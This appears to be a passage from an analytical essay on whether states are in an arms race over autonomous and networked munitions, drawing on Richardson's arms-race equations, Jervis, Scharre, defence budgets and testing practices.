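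Even a genuine arms race may not be a mistake. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that a build-up is a state's best policy if its security environment requires one. He considers a race dangerous when a state arms more than its situation calls for, which leaves it less secure and makes war unnecessarily likely.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, described an arms race with a pair of equations in 1919. Let x and y be the two sides' stocks of arms:

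dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one side's stock grows. This rate rises with the rival's stock, at the reaction rates k and l, and falls with the burden of the side's own stock, at the cost rates a and b. The constants g and h are grievances, or reasons to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons.

Suppose two identical sides start with no arms, each with a grievance of 1 and a reaction rate of 0.9. If the cost rate is 1, each side's stock of arms, x, levels off when 0.9x − x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 10. If the cost rate is 0.5, the reaction always outweighs the burden, and both stocks grow without limit.

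| Years from start | Each side's stock, cost rate 1 | Each side's stock, cost rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 134 |

After one year the two cases look much alike. The stable pair, which will never exceed 10, still grows by more than 10 per cent a year for its first seven years. Growth from nearly nothing is always fast in percentage terms, so almost any new kind of weapon would pass a test of pace in its early years. A few years of rapid buying can't show whether the two sides will settle or keep expanding their arsenals.

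The stocks settle if the product of the cost rates, ab, is larger than the product of the reaction rates, kl. Cheap weapons plausibly lower the cost rates, which is a reason to worry about drones that wouldn't apply to aircraft carriers. But the stocks grow without limit only if both sides react to each other. If one side in the cheap case ignores the other, its stock settles at 2 and its rival's at 5.6. So evidence that only one government is responding doesn't show a runaway race.

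Nobody has measured these rates for networked munitions, and governments don't follow equations. Gray, without naming Richardson, complained that a "particularly mindless mechanistic model" still attracted many commentators. Richardson's model is most useful for showing what evidence an argument needs. Someone who predicts endless growth, for example, must explain why the reactions would outweigh the costs.

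### The rivalries compared

The table applies the four tests. The last test is split in two because the answer for attack drones differs from the answer for weapons that share targets.

| Test | Russia and Ukraine | United States and China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Yes, at war | Yes, especially over Taiwan | Clear for India and Pakistan; Turkey, Israel and European states have various rivals |
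| Unusual pace | Yes | Huge US requests, mostly unfunded; Chinese spending unknown | More models and makers; spending unclear |
| Reaction to the rival | Yes, sometimes within months | Partly | Little direct evidence |
| Both have attack drones | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Both have weapons that share targets | Reported in small Ukrainian groups; little sign in Russia | Tests and claims; no confirmed combat use | Mainly manufacturers' claims |

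The war between Russia and Ukraine provides the clearest evidence of each side reacting to the other's weapons. Jammers made automated guidance and fibre-optic cables more valuable, and faster Russian drones led Ukraine to build faster interceptors. Jennings proposed that an arms race in quality requires new forms of weapon to replace old ones about every five years. Some changes in this war have come much faster, but most of them improved existing drones without making them obsolete.

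Samuel Huntington's 1958 definition, which Jennings adopts, would exclude the case because it covers only peacetime increases in arms. The exclusion matters because one reason to study arms races is to find out whether they lead to war, and here the war came first. The war also makes a rapid build-up unsurprising, since both armies need to replace what they lose every day.

The war may still drive competition elsewhere. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and are likely to accelerate competition between great powers. They describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging knowledge. But they stress that they are judging the direction of the effect, not its size, so the acceleration could be small.

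American and Chinese reactions are harder to match to each other. Replicator was a response to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people, not specifically to Chinese swarms. Hegseth later justified the Autonomous Warfare Command by pointing to Ukraine. CNA's study of Chinese writings attributes China's interest partly to fear of American progress, but Chinese analysts also cite foreign wars. Both countries therefore seem to be responding partly to each other and partly to wars fought by other countries.

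The dates are consistent with an arms race but do not prove one. The United States tested its Perdix drones in 2016, reports of a Chinese vehicle that could launch 48 drones appeared in 2020, and the American Replicator program followed in 2023. Two countries with access to the same cheap cameras, radios and processors might have produced that sequence without reacting to each other.

The pace of a military build-up can be a misleading sign of an arms race, as China's overall military spending shows. In *Racing toward Tragedy?*, Liff and Ikenberry (2014) reported that China's official defence budget had nearly quintupled since 2002, which works out at about 14 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. But the economy was growing so fast that defence's share of it stayed roughly constant, and they concluded that the Asia-Pacific was not in a full-scale arms race. They found some competition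 caused by the security dilemma, however, and warned that it could become much worse.

The available estimate of Chinese drone spending can't settle the question, because it assumes from the start that China spends like the United States.

### Spread without a race

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition from 16 countries. The count is good evidence that the technology has spread. It is weak evidence of an arms race, because the weapons vary greatly in autonomy and the count doesn't show how many each army owns or whether they can coordinate.

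India and Pakistan are the most likely pair to start a regional arms race. They are long-standing enemies, both have nuclear weapons, and they attacked each other with drones in May 2025. Kempkey and colleagues add that the two now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, so each may find it easier to obtain new weapons when the other does. But drone attacks by both sides don't show that the drones coordinated their targeting, and each country also buys weapons with other threats in mind. India, for example, has a disputed border with China.

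Turkey and Israel fit the pattern less well. Israel's Harpy dates from the early 1990s, long before the present competition, and Turkey makes the Kargu for export as well as for its own forces. European governments have an obvious rival in Russia, but they can respond with artillery, air defences or ordinary drones, so higher European defence spending is not by itself evidence of a race in cooperating munitions.

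Prestige can also drive purchases. A history of the arms trade excerpted by Perlego contrasts the late nineteenth-century naval race between Chile and Argentina, which was largely about status, with Japan's build-up in the same period, which served a plan to dominate Korea. The South American race ended quickly and peacefully because nothing vital was at stake. Turkey's pro-government media were pleased by the UN report on the Kargu-2, which suggests that prestige plays some role in drones too, although it doesn't show why the army bought them.

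Some of the spread is simple copying. The American LUCAS drone imitates Iran's Shahed, which Russia also adapted for use against Ukraine. An army that copies a cheap and successful weapon may only be filling a gap it had neglected, and would probably have copied the weapon whichever country had invented it.

### Reasons to buy that a rival didn't create

One way to check whether a government is reacting to a rival's weapon is to ask whether it would still want its own if the rival had nothing similar. Ukraine would almost certainly want drones that coordinate even if Russia had none. It needs drones that can finish an attack because Russia jams radio links, and software that lets one operator handle several drones because it is short of people. The war with Iran gave the United States its own reason to buy cheap weapons.

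Companies also add to the pressure to arm. Jervis observed that states find it especially hard to cooperate if a military-industrial complex pressures them into valuing arms for their own sake. Swarmer's president has urged NATO governments to adopt systems like the ones his company sells. His advice may be sound, but a company in that position would give it whether or not Russia was ahead.

In Richardson's model, these motives belong to the grievance term, not the reaction rate, so they would raise the level of arms without causing runaway growth. If a government would have bought 80 of its 100 new drones whatever its rival did, only 20 are a response to the rival, and counting all 100 would exaggerate its reaction fivefold.

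Gray pointed out in 1971 that a state probably can't ignore a rival's build-up just because it believes the motives are domestic. China has little reason to care whether an American drone exists because of a lobbyist or a war plan, since the drone can hit a ship either way. Arms bought for reasons unrelated to a rival could therefore start a race that nobody intended, but only if the rival responds.

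### A danger, a contest to win or the wrong name

One can argue that the race is real and dangerous without showing that spending has surged. Altmann and Sauer argue from speed: if the side with faster software wins, both sides have a reason to remove people from decisions. Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but describes much the same danger. He quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Both sides could end up with less control of their forces and no lasting advantage.

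Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that machines make wars easier to start. If fewer of its own soldiers die, an attacking government faces less opposition at home, and rivals of similar strength may enter small conflicts that later escalate. This danger would remain even if the weapons killed no more civilians than human soldiers do, and it could grow as the weapons improved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of "sleepwalking" into an arms race, so they describe a risk rather than a race that has already begun.

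Their argument is stronger on incentives than on timing. In 2024 they wrote that Replicator promised a drastic shift towards autonomous, cooperative units within a few years, but the programme fell well short of its target. The Pentagon had a real incentive to automate, but it also had problems buying, testing and connecting the machines.

American officials who want to win the race reason differently. According to Lawfare, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". Vice-President JD Vance warned that if America paused AI development, people could end up dominated by Chinese AI. Neither remark was specifically about munitions, but both express a fear of holding back alone.

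Jervis's analysis shows why that fear isn't foolish. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, arming alone at 8, an arms competition at 5, and being unarmed while its rival arms at 0. It prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, yet it should hold back only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that its rival will too. If being caught unarmed were less disastrous, at 3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

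The case for building up is stronger still if China intends to take Taiwan by force. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state but to take more care with one that is merely insecure. Thousands of cheap weapons able to sink an invasion fleet might prevent a war. But this argument supports having enough weapons to defeat an invasion, not staying ahead of China in every kind of autonomy.

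It is also unclear what winning such a race would mean. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story. This is also true of swarms. China has shown more drones under one operator, Ukraine has reported more combat use, and the United States has published better test records, but none of these measures establishes who would win a battle.

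Scharre objects to the label "arms race" mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons, and a country may benefit far more from using AI across its economy than from putting it in bombs.

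That objection is persuasive for AI as a whole but much less so for networked munitions, which are plainly weapons. An air force can count the 28,000 cheap cruise missiles it hopes to buy, but it can't as easily count how many of them cooperate, because that depends on software. Golden Horde's bombs, for example, were ordinary Small Diameter Bombs until engineers changed their noses and software.

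Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, but that term doesn't fit perfectly either. Liff and Ikenberry reserve it for cases in which both sides would be content with the status quo and arm only because they can't be sure of each other. If one side wants to change it, the other is right to see a threat, and reassurance won't help much. The competition over Taiwan probably involves both mutual uncertainty and a desire to change the status quo. Chinese research on swarms covers both an invasion and the protection of China's own ships.

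These weapons make the two motives difficult to tell apart. Liff and Ikenberry, summarising Jervis, say the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can distinguish offensive from defensive forces. A lorry that launches 48 drones could support a landing on Taiwan or help repel one. Kempkey and colleagues leave open whether new military technology will favour attack or defence, but say this will partly determine how the competition affects the risk of great-power war.

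### The spending argument in 2026

Scharre also argued that the Pentagon was spending far too little on AI to be in an arms race. He cited an estimate that it spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Five years later, the Pentagon was asking for far more, so his argument needs checking against what it requested and what Congress has granted.

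The total budget gives Scharre some support. Senate appropriators proposed about $1.1 trillion for fiscal 2027, up from $700 billion in 2020, which is an average increase of at most 6.7 per cent a year before inflation. Prices rose quickly in those years, so real growth was probably within Wallace's normal range or below it. If Congress also passed the $350 billion that President Trump wants, the average would rise to about 11 per cent before inflation, with the extra growth concentrated at the end. That would look much more like a race, although the Pentagon would use most of the money for other things.

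The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is a more direct test. An increase from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion would equal about 5 per cent of a $1.1 trillion budget. Added to normal growth of 4 to 5 per cent, this one increase would bring the Pentagon close to Wallace's threshold. The roughly $4 billion that DAWG might receive through the ordinary budget would add only about a third of a percentage point. Scharre's conclusion therefore holds for the money Congress seems likely to grant, but it would have been in serious doubt if the Pentagon had received everything it requested.

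DAWG's figures don't cover all American spending on autonomy, so they are not directly comparable with Scharre's 0.7 per cent. They also cover much more than cooperative targeting, including defences against drones.

A deeper problem with using budgets is that Wallace's thresholds apply to a country's whole military spending, which a race in one weapon may hardly affect. Scharre himself calls the US-Soviet nuclear competition a classic arms race, yet total American spending grew by only about 6 per cent a year in Jennings's long period. Cheap software makes the problem worse, because an army could transform its drones without visibly changing its spending. At $150 each, guidance modules for a million drones would cost $150 million, or about 0.014 per cent of a $1.1 trillion budget.

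Counts of weapons and software licences would be better measures than spending, but governments publish few of them. On the public evidence, American spending does not yet prove that there is an arms race in autonomous munitions, but it does not rule one out either.

### Has competition led states to cut testing?

Scharre's greatest practical worry was that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to field weapons before testing them properly. This is plausible, because a government that skips three months of tests gets its weapon three months earlier and suffers for it only if something goes wrong. If its rival does the same, neither gains time on the other, and both have less reliable weapons.

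Armed forces also accept risks that most civilian organisations would not. Scharre reports that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Commanders used to such losses may tolerate a new system with known faults. But they also want weapons that work, and an unreliable swarm could endanger their own troops first.

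His best documented example of a programme that cut testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the priority given to a funding deadline.

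The Osprey shows that shortcuts can kill people, but also that they can happen without an arms race. Budget deadlines and impatient managers were enough to cause them, and the United States was not racing anyone to build such an aircraft. If investigators found that a drone programme had skipped tests, they would still have to show that fear of a rival was the reason.

The cases of states developing or using networked weapons provide evidence of pressure but no documented example of the whole chain. Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning he considers delay more dangerous than AI systems that don't fully follow human intentions. The rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might shorten testing, as Senator Gallego feared, but no new version seems to be public.

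The Navy's drone boat trials are also ambiguous. They continued after sailors warned of a danger to life, but they would be evidence of a race to the bottom only if the Navy had put the boats into service without fixing the faults, and nobody has reported that it did.

Testing can also be poor without anyone having cut it. A 2019 RAND assessment, quoted by Scharre, found the Pentagon's processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". The problem it described was a failure to develop adequate methods. In Ukraine, soldiers often find out how well new equipment works by using it in combat, because waiting is also dangerous when an attack may come the next day. An American programme preparing for a possible war years from now doesn't have the same reason to hurry.

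### Can talk of a race start one?

The choice of words can close off an option. In 1903 a British army memorandum on building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared the possible outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would, which strongly biased the conclusion towards building. Officials who describe autonomous weapons as a race to win make a similar omission if they compare only winning with losing.

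Liff and Ikenberry argue that government rhetoric can create or worsen a spiral by changing how rivals judge each other's intentions. The earlier example of a government deciding whether to hold back shows how small that change might need to be. Officials would hold back if they were 75 per cent confident of their rival's restraint, but they would arm if a series of speeches about victory reduced that confidence to 65 per cent, even though the rival had built no extra weapons.

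Exaggeration can have a similar effect in Richardson's model. With a reaction rate of 0.9 and a cost rate of 1, both sides' stocks settle at 10. If each side believes the other has 20 per cent more weapons than it does, the effective reaction rate becomes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which exceeds the cost rate, so the stocks no longer settle. Chinese television, American budget requests and company advertisements could all produce errors of that size.

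The evidence that this has happened is weaker than the reasoning. Scharre records that in 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States was not yet in an AI arms race. By 2020 Will Roper, who bought weapons for the Air Force, wrote of a "digital arms race with China". But reports of China's 48-drone launcher appeared that year, so the later speeches can't be why China began such work. Despite years of warnings about China, Congress hasn't paid for most of the Pentagon's drone plan.

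Talk about a rival's weapons is also sometimes accurate. If China is preparing to use swarms against Taiwan, American officials can hardly avoid mentioning it, and silence might encourage an attack. They could still distinguish between a weapon China has shown on television, one it has tested against jamming and one it has put into service. Scharre suggests that governments should avoid claims of an arms race and explain publicly how they test their weapons.

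American budget requests are meant to persuade Congress, but foreign planners read them too. If Beijing assumed DAWG would receive the $54.6 billion requested, it would be preparing for a programme nearly 14 times as large as the one the ordinary budget may provide.
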